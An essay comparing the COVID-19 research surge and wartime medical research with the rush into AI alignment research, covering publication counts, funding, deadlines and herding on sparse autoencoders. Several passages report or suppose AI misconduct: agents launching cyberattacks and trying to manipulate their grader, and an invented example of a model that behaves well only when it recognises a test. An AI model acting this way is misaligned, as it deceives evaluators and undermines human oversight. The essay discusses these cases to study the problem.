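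Publications fell more slowly than deaths partly because papers take time to write and review. Preprints, which avoid most of that wait, began to fall much earlier. Whitaker and colleagues found that preprints peaked at more than 4,000 in May 2020 and declined through 2022, while journals kept publishing about 10,000 COVID-19 articles a month. New work may have been slowing long before journal totals showed it, or researchers may have felt less urgency to share results before review.

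A share of 1.9% is still large. Scopus added about 363,000 items in an average month between 2020 and mid-2024, so 1.9% is almost 7,000 items a month. Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas counted only about 900 coronavirus papers a year from 2015 to 2019. But the 1.9% probably overstates how much research on the disease continues, because Ioannidis and colleagues' search picks up any item with COVID-19 in its abstract. A 2024 study of office rents that mentions the pandemic there in passing would count.

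The number of papers on one small topic, how the virus affects the reproductive system, rose rapidly until 2021, levelled off, and then fell rapidly from 2022 to 2025, according to *SARS-CoV-2 and reproductive system*. Research on other topics, such as long COVID, may have declined less.

Scientists also stopped citing new COVID-19 papers so heavily. Ioannidis and colleagues counted how many of each year's 100 most cited papers, across all of science, were about COVID-19:

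| Year of publication | Counted at the end of that year | Counted in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 92 | 65 |
| 2021 | 57 | 24 |
| 2022 | 47 | 19 |
| 2023 | 4 | 7 |
| 2024 (to July) | – | 5 |

The last column compares papers of different ages, since those from 2020 had four years for other papers to overtake them. The middle column compares papers at the same age and shows a sudden drop between 2022 and 2023. Ioannidis and colleagues think that some editors may still expect COVID-19 papers to raise their journals' citation rates, and that fewer citations will gradually discourage researchers from writing more of them.

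### Who stayed

For 584,397 authors, more than half of all citations to their work are to their COVID-19 papers. Almost four in five of these authors had published fewer than five full papers, though Ioannidis and colleagues describe the group as a large new scientific workforce. The group would include a medical student who helped with one case report in 2020 and then became a family doctor.

The narrower count, which requires at least five full papers, gives 125,523 authors, or 11% of the established authors who wrote on COVID-19. Even this count measures only where authors' citations came from. A kidney specialist with 300 citations from 30 kidney papers and 400 from one 2020 paper on COVID-19 would have 57% of their career citations from COVID-19, but might have returned to kidney research in 2021.

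Leading scientists, the top 2% of each subfield by citations, are a better guide to who kept working on the disease. In 2021, more than half of those still active published on COVID-19 in 12 of the 174 subfields. By 2023, only four subfields remained above half: emergency and critical care medicine, virology, public health and geriatrics. These fields would be expected to stay involved, and Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that the work may now draw on more relevant expertise.

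Lighter involvement hardly declined over the same two years. The number of subfields in which at least a tenth of leading scientists published on COVID-19 fell from 107 to 100. A scientist needed only one COVID-19 paper a year to be counted, so many of them may have spent nearly all their time on other work.

Of the 300 authors with the most influential COVID-19 work in August 2021, 186 were still in the top 300 three years later. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that researchers often keep citing early papers even when better ones appear. Forty-one of the 300 were not COVID-19 researchers but editors, journalists or columnists at major journals.

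To find out who returned to their old subjects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They could use Hill and colleagues' pivot measure to compare an author's papers from 2024 with those from before the pandemic. A small pivot would suggest a return, while a large one would mean the author had stayed with COVID-19 or moved to a third subject.

Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that some teams will find it hard to return to their earlier research. A laboratory that stopped its kidney studies in 2020 may have lost its patients, samples and trained staff by 2023. Its members may then keep publishing on COVID-19 because that is the subject they have data on.

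### Temporary money and reusable methods

Much of the early public money was too short-term to support a career. By late April 2020 the NIH had received an extra $3.5 billion for COVID-19 research, according to Gross and Sampat. To spend it quickly, the agency gave priority to one-year supplements to existing grants. These supplements did not need peer review. A working laboratory can start within weeks on such funding, but one year of money doesn't cover a doctorate or give a university enough reason to create a permanent post.

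COVID-19 researchers also had less need to build institutions of their own. Virologists could still publish in virology journals, and economists in economics journals. This made it easy for researchers to take up COVID-19 work in 2020 and to drop it later.

Researchers could use most of the methods that lasted, such as platform trials and preprint servers, on other diseases. Laboratories that learned to detect the coronavirus in sewage can look for other viruses in the same samples. Vaccine makers can change the genetic instructions in an mRNA vaccine to target a different virus. Long COVID, however, gives researchers a continuing reason to study COVID-19 itself.

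Even methods with many uses can lose their funding. In 2025 the US government terminated COVID-19 research grants and mRNA vaccine contracts. Scientists hoped to use mRNA for many other purposes, but by then many people associated it mainly with COVID-19. A method that becomes famous in an emergency may gain funding quickly but also become caught up in political disputes over that emergency.

### After earlier epidemics

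Research on H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika fell even more steeply after its peak than COVID-19 research did. Ioannidis and colleagues found that the 2020 increase in research on all three diseases came entirely from papers that also concerned COVID-19.

Coronavirus research had surged before, when SARS appeared in 2003. By the late 2010s, it was a small field whose output grew by only about 3% a year, so experienced researchers were scarce in 2020.

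It is hard to say how much better prepared the world would have been if coronavirus research had not shrunk after SARS. A larger field might not have produced vaccines much faster, since the few researchers who kept working on coronaviruses had already worked out how to hold the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. It would more likely have helped with drugs. If someone had paid to develop the SARS-era compound behind Paxlovid before 2020, researchers might have had a promising antiviral to test in the first months of the pandemic. But the funder would have had to guess which kind of virus would cause the next pandemic.

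### A wartime surge that lasted

The Second World War is the best-studied case of emergency research with lasting effects. In June 1940 President Franklin D. Roosevelt set up a committee of civilian scientists, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, to develop military technology. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts by the end of the war.

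OSRD paid universities and companies to do the research in their own laboratories, a new arrangement for the federal government. Contracts often ran for only six months, but contractors understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Many began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract.

Bush's agency chose the contractors who could deliver results fastest, which concentrated the money. Gross and Sampat report that MIT and Caltech received more than a third of it, and that ten states received more than 90%. MIT ran most of the radar programme from a single building.

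This concentration had effects until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that OSRD's spending set off clusters of technological invention across the country and led to more high-tech start-ups and jobs. They think the effects lasted because companies and inventors benefit from being near one another, so early growth in a place attracts more.

Cold War spending makes that explanation hard to test, because the government kept buying electronics and missiles after 1945, often from the same places. In their earlier chapter, Gross and Sampat say they are still studying how much the clusters sustained themselves and how much they depended on later federal money.

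### Medical research after the war

The medical part of the effort is closer to the COVID-19 case. OSRD's Committee on Medical Research spent only about $400 million in today's money, less than 1% of the current NIH budget. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, sorted its contracts and 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 by medical subject heading. Their main comparison is a version of difference-in-differences:

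papers = subject + year + (gap in that year × funded).

"Funded" is 1 if the committee had any contract on the subject and 0 otherwise. The gap for 1950, for example, is how much more the funded subjects had grown since 1930 than the others.

Funded subjects that scientists had barely studied before 1940 grew the most. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* uses the comparison to estimate that, decades later, these subjects still had about 60% more papers than they would have had otherwise, while established subjects had just under 20% more. The result for established subjects is weaker evidence that the war mattered, because they were already growing before 1940 and mostly continued on the same path.

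The 60% may also include growth that would have happened without the contracts. The committee presumably chose subjects where it expected progress, and scientists had recently purified penicillin when the war began. The subject headings date from 2021 and 2022, so a wartime subject that produced little later research may have no heading and be missing from the comparison. Still, the committee was involved in nearly half of the new subjects from 1939 to 1946 that later became the most studied, although it paid for less than 1% of the papers from those years.

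The committee's work had lasting effects beyond research papers. The drug classes it had worked on produced more new medicines in the 1950s and 1960s, and the subjects it funded were more likely to enter medical textbooks. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting effects to things people could keep using, including laboratory techniques, candidate drugs, manufacturing methods, new skills, working partnerships and basic knowledge. For example, the government recruited Pfizer, a chemical company that knew how to make citric acid by fermentation, to help mass-produce penicillin. Pfizer's patent filings rose from an average of 3.4 a year between 1930 and 1945 to 42.8 a year in the 1950s, though few other firms are likely to have done as well.

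When the committee closed, the Public Health Service took over the funding of its roughly forty open contracts, which became the start of the NIH's grants to outside researchers. In 1946 the wartime penicillin panel became the NIH's first standing group of expert reviewers. The Navy and a new atomic energy agency took over other parts of OSRD's work.

### Four choices in a crisis

Gross and Sampat describe four trade-offs for governments that organise research in an emergency. These trade-offs matter for the emergency and for what remains afterwards.

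A government has to decide who sets research priorities. OSRD's scientists and military officers drew up most of its projects, while the NIH usually chooses among researchers' own proposals. Central planners may know better what users need and what factories can make, but researchers often know better what is feasible. Planning was easier in the Second World War because the military was the only customer, whereas in the pandemic hospitals, schools and employers needed different answers. As far as Gross and Sampat know, no American body listed the open questions about masks or school closures and assigned them to researchers.

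Research money can go to a few leading institutions or to many. Leading scientists should do better work on average, but a wider group may occasionally produce an unusual idea that the leaders would miss. Gross and Sampat think the choice depends partly on whether the work can be divided. In the Second World War, radar designers gained from working in one place because every part of a radar set has to fit the others, while chemists looking for a malaria drug could test compounds separately. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that favouring elite institutions would increase inequality, and the technology clusters that followed are partly what he feared.

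Patents involve a similar conflict. Several leading companies refused to sign contracts that let the government decide who would own their inventions. OSRD then let most industrial contractors keep their patents, as long as the military could use the inventions for free. This encouraged companies to assign their best people and gave them something to build on after the war. Kilgore and other critics objected that taxpayers would pay twice, first for the research and then through high prices.

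The last trade-off is how much other research to disrupt. OSRD reduced the disruption by letting many academics work at their own universities. The remaining loss is hard to see because it consists of discoveries that nobody made. Gross and Sampat argue that the more urgent the crisis, the more disruption a government should accept.

### Why some subjects lasted

During the war, the same funder supported some fields that lasted and some surges that faded. Scientists published no papers on penicillin before the war, about 450 in the peak year and roughly 150 a year afterwards. Research on malaria drugs rose sharply during the war, but the increase did not last. Generous funding and good organisation during the emergency can't explain the difference, because both subjects had them.

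Demand after the war is a better explanation. Penicillin treated infections that doctors saw every day in rich countries, and it encouraged companies to search for other antibiotics. American interest in malaria probably fell once troops left the tropics. The malaria programme had also largely succeeded. It examined more than 14,000 compounds, including chloroquine, which became a standard treatment soon after the war. A fall in papers can therefore mean that researchers have solved a problem or that they have lost interest.

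HIV research also suggests that continuing demand matters. Ioannidis and colleagues found that it gained authors far more slowly than COVID-19 research did, yet it became a lasting field. People with HIV need treatment for life, so doctors, companies and patients have continued to want better drugs.

COVID-19 has some of these advantages. The virus still circulates, long COVID remains poorly understood, and researchers can use the trial platforms and mRNA methods for other diseases. But no new agency took over the emergency research as the NIH did after the war, and most researchers could return to secure subjects. The methods therefore seem more likely to last than a separate field of COVID-19 research.

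Very few cases support this reasoning. The wartime study covers thousands of medical subjects, but they all belong to one country that won one war and then greatly increased its spending on science. The war effort had new tools, continuing demand and a successor to pay for the work, so nobody can tell which of these was essential. The epidemics add only a handful of cases, which differ both in how long the disease remained a threat and in how governments paid for research.

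## How closely urgent alignment research resembles the pandemic case

People who worry about AI began comparing it with COVID-19 in the first months of the pandemic. Most wanted to know whether governments and the public would respond sensibly to a danger experts had warned about. Few asked whether researchers would do good work in a hurry, so the published comparisons are only partly relevant to the research surge.

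### Published comparisons

In 2020 the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world gradually enough for people to notice and react. One common definition of a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people expect a slow takeoff to be safer because society could learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious.

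Krakovna argued that society had the same advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them, according to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter. Governments failed to apply the lessons of SARS. Many countries lost a month in which they could have stocked up on tests and protective equipment. In March, articles were still calling the disease no worse than flu. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

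Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been poor but gave three reasons to expect better with AI. The pandemic brought many new problems, whereas he expected the causes of misalignment to change little as AI systems became more powerful. He also thought people would have years to make decisions about AI, compared with about two months in early 2020. Finally, developers can avoid deploying a misaligned system, but nobody can reliably stop new diseases from appearing.

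Other researchers found it odd to expect fewer surprises from an unprecedented technology than from a pandemic. They also pointed out that institutions had failed at problems they already understood. American regulators had held up testing, and governments had delayed lockdowns for weeks. Shah accepted that this weakened his first reason, though not the other two. If familiar problems caused most of the failures in 2020, it is not very reassuring that AI might bring fewer new problems.

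*AI Emergency Preparedness (2024)* examines how well the US government could detect and respond to threats from AI. It draws on pandemic preparedness, as well as counter-terrorism and cybersecurity.

Jan Kulveit left alignment research for a year to work on COVID-19, partly because he could see within weeks or months whether his ideas about institutions were right. *Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) describes what limited their group, Epidemic Forecasting. It often lacked project managers who also understood research, and it worked only because its core members already knew one another. Kulveit and Leech proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people who could switch to an emergency at two days' notice and would train together for one or two weeks a year. The project later found seed money and 50 candidates, but one reader thought nobody had a good idea of what such a team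 would do about AI.

Kulveit and technicalities (2022; the second author uses a pen name) make the comparison most relevant to a research surge in *Hinges and crises*. They consider COVID-19 a useful model for any risk where much of academia suddenly turns to a topic that only a small group had studied, and spending on it grows by orders of magnitude. They expect this to happen if an alarming incident gets academics' attention. They think the pandemic is a much less useful model for an AI system that escapes control within hours.

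Alignment researchers have also discussed a "final crunch", meaning the last months or years before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. On this view, researchers can do most of the useful work only then, because they won't have systems close to the dangerous ones any sooner. One participant suggested that many people from neighbouring fields would join in at the end, as BioNTech switched from cancer to a COVID-19 vaccine. But BioNTech already knew how to make mRNA and only had to adapt it to a new target, so its switch is a better example of reusing a method than of newcomers learning an unfamiliar subject.

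### The deadline

By 2026, many people inside AI companies thought time was short. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the companies building the most advanced systems signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) identifies three claims in the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow it down is a good way to address them.

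In September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, joined the call for a slowdown, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. However, this work has no firm deadline. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists when the leaders of five companies expected AI to do all AI research. One said mid-2027, another March 2028, and a third between 2028 and 2035. A fourth gave no date, and the fifth instead predicted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030.

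Pandemic researchers had no fixed deadline either, but they could see the harm done by each week of delay. In alignment, the harm from delay depends on when a dangerous system appears. Suppose it is equally likely to appear in any of the 24 months that begin a year from now, and that a solution is worthless afterwards. Finishing in seven months instead of six would then do no harm. Finishing in 19 months instead of 18 would add a 1-in-24 chance, about 4%, of losing the entire benefit. Averaged over the possible dates, this loss is fairly similar to a steady monthly death toll. But nobody sees it build up, and public pressure may come too late.

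Some warning signs are visible. Amodei cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents launched cyber activities against unrelated targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to manipulate the system that was grading them. The incident did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. But a more important advance might go unnoticed. A reader of *Hinges and crises* objected that when someone in a laboratory has a good idea and starts writing code, outsiders can't tell whether it will lead to another game-playing program or something far more powerful.

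AI companies can also move their own deadlines. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building such a model. Smaller research projects at the company continued.

Like a pause in AI training, lockdowns bought time for COVID-19 researchers, but they also closed many laboratories. A training pause can instead free people for safety work. UA.News reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

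Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model in AI capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this delay hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, less time than many COVID-19 trials took to recruit patients.

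The urgency is similar, but the alignment deadline is harder to see and easier to postpone. Shah expected several more years when he wrote in 2020, and he was right. The letter and the two essays suggest that many of the people closest to the work no longer expect several more.

### How researchers measure success

Counting deaths in the RECOVERY trial could show whether dexamethasone worked, since patients can't choose to survive just because they are being studied. An AI model, however, may recognise a test and behave differently in it. NDTV Profit reports Amodei's concern that powerful models may evade assessments.

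Here is an invented example of a model that misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test:

| | Before new safety training | After new safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in real tasks | 5% | 5% |
| Share of tests the model recognises | 90% | 99% |
| Misbehaviour that testers observe | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Suppose training cuts a model's failure rate in safety tests from 0.5% to 0.05%, but only by teaching the model to spot tests. The testers would think the model had become ten times safer. Recruiting more patients would have fixed many small COVID-19 trials, but running more tests on this model would only measure the misleading 0.05% more precisely.

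The cell-culture experiments with hydroxychloroquine are a closer parallel to alignment research than the trials are, because conditions in the dish did not match those in a patient's lungs. But scientists could then test whether the drug worked in patients. Alignment researchers can observe some failures outside tests, such as an agent breaking into a computer without permission, but nobody can run a trial that counts how often a method prevents the outcome they fear most, a lasting loss of human control.

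Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might eventually let researchers check a model's aims without relying on its behaviour, but its methods are still limited. Until they improve, testing is the weakest part of the comparison, because pandemic researchers relied on the large trials and the vaccine results to discover which of their ideas were wrong.

### Earlier knowledge

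In both cases, a small specialist field had done important work before others arrived. Vaccine designers could build on earlier coronavirus research, and vaccines had worked against many other viruses. So there was good reason to expect that some vaccine would work against COVID-19, even if nobody knew which one.

Alignment researchers have experience with today's models, but no one has aligned a system much more capable than people. Those who made the earlier comparisons disagree about how useful the existing work will be. If Shah is right that the causes of misalignment will stay much the same, researchers can study them in weaker systems and build up knowledge as coronavirus specialists did. Supporters of the final-crunch view think the systems that matter do not exist yet, which would make much of today's work preparation.

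A further worry is that fixing the visible failures in AI systems might leave only undetected ones. Vaccine designers had no comparable problem in early 2020, because they were working from the genome of the virus that was killing people.

Alignment may also need a wider range of knowledge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, thinks substantial breakthroughs will require ideas and tools from several disciplines. Outsiders helped in the pandemic when they brought relevant knowledge, as the aerosol scientists did. That part of the comparison seems sound, but relevant outside knowledge is harder to identify when the specialists disagree about what a solution would look like.

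### Copying and keeping a solution

A successful alignment method might be easier to distribute than a COVID-19 vaccine, which needed factories, vials and months of production. The method might be a training procedure that another company could copy within days, so there need not be a shortage like that of vaccine doses in early 2021.

Backing more vaccines improved the odds because one success was enough to help a great many people. Having more AI developers worsens the odds for alignment, since any one of them might fail in a way that harms everyone. Suppose someone finds a good alignment method and five companies each have a 90% chance of applying it correctly. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even a method that is easy to copy may therefore protect people poorly if some developers use it badly or skip it to save money.

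This calculation assumes that a single badly aligned system would be disastrous. A later comparison, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, is more hopeful about imperfect solutions. It draws on the course of the whole pandemic and argues that society will have to live with very capable AI once it exists, as it had to live with the virus. It concludes that alignment researchers should stop looking for a perfect solution and accept ones that are good enough. One reader replied that this makes sense only if people would survive a partial failure, because aiming for a typical outcome doesn't help if that outcome is as bad as the worst one.

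An alignment method may also stop working, as antibody treatments did when the virus changed. Doctors could see those failures in laboratory tests and in patients. AI models are replaced much faster than drugs, and each new model could differ enough to need checking again. The pandemic is therefore a fair guide to the need for repeated testing, but it doesn't reliably indicate how widely a single success would apply.

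### Access to the models

Anyone could download the virus's genome in January 2020, and within months most hospitals had patients to study. The most advanced AI models, by contrast, belong to a few companies. Outside researchers can study models that developers have released, but they usually can't inspect unreleased ones or repeat their training.

Companies have taken some steps to involve outsiders. Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, including to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments. The evaluators could publish their findings, with limited restrictions for security and confidentiality. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, and said it wanted to support approaches that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories.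 That money pays for researchers' time but does not by itself give them access to unreleased models.

Better security makes alignment research harder by restricting access to the models. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers so that thieves can't easily copy them. There were also good reasons to restrict samples of a dangerous virus, but scientists could design a vaccine from the published genome alone. Alignment researchers have no similarly harmless description of a frontier model that they could work from instead of the model itself.

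Alignment research resembles the pandemic cases in which the data were closed. An outsider who wants to check a company's results on an unreleased model is more like the doctors who questioned Surgisphere than the biologists who used open data to refute the HIV preprint.

### Commercial rivalry

Vaccine companies competed to solve the problem, and patients benefited when any of them succeeded sooner. AI companies compete mainly to build more capable systems, which makes alignment urgent. If one company releases its next model sooner, alignment researchers everywhere may have less time.

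Amodei thinks companies can compete on safety too. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies often become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is real but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. He thinks this harm outweighs the benefit because even the best current safety practices seem to him woefully inadequate.

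Vaccine makers had too little reason to build extra capacity, because most of the benefit would have gone to other people. IFP similarly warns that the risk AI misuse poses to the public could far exceed a company's incentive to prevent it.

Governments could correct this for vaccines by promising to buy doses that met a known standard. A similar promise would be harder to make for alignment, because governments would first have to specify a test that a model could not pass just by recognising that it was being tested. Amodei instead proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, possibly with exemptions from competition law. The closest pandemic example is the effort to get drug companies to share trial protocols, but those companies did not have to agree to make their products more slowly.

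### AI systems as researchers

COVID-19 research grew in 2020 because more people worked on it, and many of them had to learn an unfamiliar subject. If the July letter is right about automation, AI systems could soon do much of alignment research. Participants in the final-crunch discussion imagined new research tools arriving every month or more often, and suggested that some people should work full-time teaching others to use them.

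Faster research would not help much if people still had to check it at their old speed. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of experiments and ten weeks of checking. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the project still takes 11 weeks. Researchers could let AI do the checking too, but they are still trying to find out whether they can trust AI systems. Vaccine researchers did not have this problem because they did not depend on the virus to do their work.

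AI also speeds up the capabilities research that makes alignment urgent. If alignment needs four years and dangerous systems are three years away, doubling the speed of both kinds of research cuts the time alignment needs to two years, but dangerous systems then arrive in eighteen months, so alignment is still late. Alignment researchers gain only if AI helps with safety more than with capabilities, or if companies choose to use it that way. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small example of such a choice, since it applies to capabilities research but lets the company use the new model for safety work in the meantime.

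More capable AI could speed up alignment research while also increasing the danger that research is meant to reduce, whereas better laboratory tools helped scientists in the pandemic without making the virus spread faster. If AI does most alignment research, findings about how human newcomers to COVID-19 research fared may become much less relevant, but the shortage of careful reviewers in 2020 could become more relevant.

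### Whether it is the closest analogue

The main reason to use the pandemic as a comparison is what it can show about researchers. No other recent emergency drew so many of them to one subject so quickly. They used preprints, video calls and public data, much as alignment researchers do now, and many applied machine learning. Metascientists can use publication records to track those who switched subjects and compare them with colleagues who did not. Large trials also established which of several popular treatments worked, so we can see where the effort went wrong. It is hard to find a better-documented parallel to the situation *Hinges and crises* describes, in which a small field faces a sudden alarm and a flood of newcomers and money.

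The argument against the comparison is that alignment and the pandemic differ most in what determines whether research succeeds. Pandemic scientists could study the virus freely, measure the results and rely on companies to want a solution. Wartime research in the 1940s looks closer to alignment in access and rivalry. A few organisations did much of the work in secret, and scientists feared that an enemy would finish first, while some were building the dangerous technology themselves. HIV/AIDS looks closer in difficulty. Researchers have worked on it for more than four decades without producing an effective vaccine, and doctors learned to combine drugs because the virus evolved resistance to single ones.

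Neither wartime science nor HIV research is a better comparison on every feature. The wartime scientists had a military customer who could test a radar set or a bomb, and HIV research grew too slowly to show what happens when a field fills with newcomers in a few months. COVID-19 is probably the closest observed case of how scientists behave when they rush to one problem. It is a much weaker guide to the chance that they will solve alignment, and the measurement problem is a better starting point for estimating that chance than the speed of the vaccines.

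## Whether alignment research shows the same patterns

If scientists behave similarly whenever they rush to one problem, alignment research should by now have many newcomers and some overcrowded methods. Its studies should be small and hard to compare, unless somebody has organised the testing and funding better than most governments did in 2020. The records for 2025 and 2026 are much sparser than those of the pandemic, but they allow a rough check.

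### Newcomers

The number of full-time researchers has grown steadily. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Technical AI safety includes alignment and related work, such as defending models against misuse. The author drew on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, but calls the final figures intuitive guesses. One reader noticed that the author kept revising earlier years upwards, and suspected that the true number for 2025 was 50–100% higher. Even 1,200 people would be far fewer than the 245,000 established authors who began publishing on COVID-19 in 2020.

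Papers have multiplied much faster. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers at ten leading AI conferences, mainly to show how rarely they deal with harm to Black communities:

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The figures are approximate, because the count leaves out preprints and a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. But an eightfold rise in two years is hard to explain by a full-time workforce that doubled in three. Many of the papers probably came from students and machine-learning researchers who also work on other subjects, much as most COVID-19 authors stayed in their usual fields. Some authors may hardly have changed subject, because once machine-learning researchers were mainly studying language models, a paper on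 stopping those models from giving harmful answers would count as safety research.

Neither source measures how far authors had moved from their earlier work, so neither can show whether newcomers to alignment suffer a pivot penalty. Researchers could find out by applying Hill and colleagues' measure to the conference papers.

Companies can also move people quickly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a company-wide effort that Anthropic began in April 2026 to protect its systems. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The engineers were not doing alignment research, and much of the work, such as reducing the number of accounts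 with access to customer data, was close to ordinary software engineering, so their pivots were probably small.

### One popular method

Judging by the pandemic, we would expect researchers to crowd into topics that are convenient to study. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% fall into three areas: interpretability, alignment training, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only 14 papers are mainly about models that scheme or deceive. Convenience may be part of the reason, since 94% of the papers use automated measurements, which a team can run on a freely available model without recruiting anyone. But these areas are broad, so a third of the field could work on interpretability without all testing the same idea.

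Research on sparse autoencoders is a better candidate for herding. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that takes a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and represents it as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, matches something people can understand, such as a place name or an intention to deceive.

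Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. At one point, Google DeepMind described the team's two main goals as making sparse autoencoders work on larger models and studying them further. The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* includes 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026. That suggests a young and busy literature, though a survey's selection of studies can't show how fast the literature grew.

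In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team tested whether the method was useful by trying to detect harmful requests to a model, including those that contained a jailbreak, a trick to get past the model's safeguards. They compared features from sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit directly to the model's activity using labelled examples. They kept some jailbreaks out of the training data to see which detector coped better with new ones.

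The linear probe was nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features did help Smith and colleagues find faults in their data. The harmful and harmless requests came from separate datasets with different formatting, so a detector could tell them apart without recognising harm, just as the X-ray models had learned to recognise hospitals. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probe too.

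Other teams had similar disappointments. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes, though they could not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

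Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and guessed that their field had invested too much in them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that by December 2025 the team had shifted more generally from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on practical problems.

### Whether the concentration was a mistake

A method can deserve a lot of effort even if it will probably fail. Smith and colleagues think the large investment in sparse autoencoders made most sense while they might still have transformed all other kinds of interpretability work. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of making that work five times as productive, while an ordinary project is certain to make it 10% more productive. The risky method's expected gain is 40%, four times that of the ordinary project. As with drug trials, though, this is a better reason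 to fund the first few teams than to add another when dozens are already working on the method.

The autoencoder teams also had a better reason than the hydroxychloroquine teams to work on the same thing, because researchers can improve an algorithm, whereas a malaria drug stays the same however many hospitals test it. Smith and colleagues point to a later version, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that seems to have made substantial progress on known flaws. They add that fixable flaws are very hard to tell from fundamental ones.

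The field lacked an early comparison with a simple alternative. Smith and colleagues want future work to put much less effort into the trade-off between using few features and reproducing the model's activity accurately. Progress on that trade-off resembles a drug's success in cell culture, because it doesn't show that the method helps with a task anyone cares about. Kantamneni and colleagues found few negative results in the earlier literature, and the positive studies they reviewed each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

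None of this shows that teams copied one another, since each may have chosen the most exciting method available. DeepMind had also made the method more convenient by releasing pretrained autoencoders. Still, one of the teams most committed to the method came to think that too much effort was concentrated on it.

### Benchmarks in place of large trials

Alignment researchers have shared ways to measure results, which many COVID-19 trials lacked. They can use HarmBench for jailbreaks, MASK for deception and SAEBench for sparse autoencoders. Petri, a publicly available auditing tool, tests how a model behaves over several turns of conversation. Two teams that use the same benchmark can compare their results more easily than two hospitals that measured different outcomes.

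But RECOVERY not only measured deaths the same way everywhere, it also fixed what each treatment would be compared with and assigned patients to treatments at random. Teams that share a benchmark can still use different models, compare their methods with weak alternatives, and try as many versions as they like before reporting the best one. The autoencoder results show how much the choice of alternative matters. A benchmark is also a proxy for behaviour in real use, whereas RECOVERY measured the outcome that doctors want to prevent.

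The case against sparse autoencoders therefore built up from several small studies. Smith and colleagues did not think their own result alone justified changing direction. They were persuaded partly because other teams had found similar weaknesses when using the method to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour.

Independent checking may be rare in alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also harsh, because other teams can usually repeat a study only after it appears. A fairer test would count how many older papers others have since checked.

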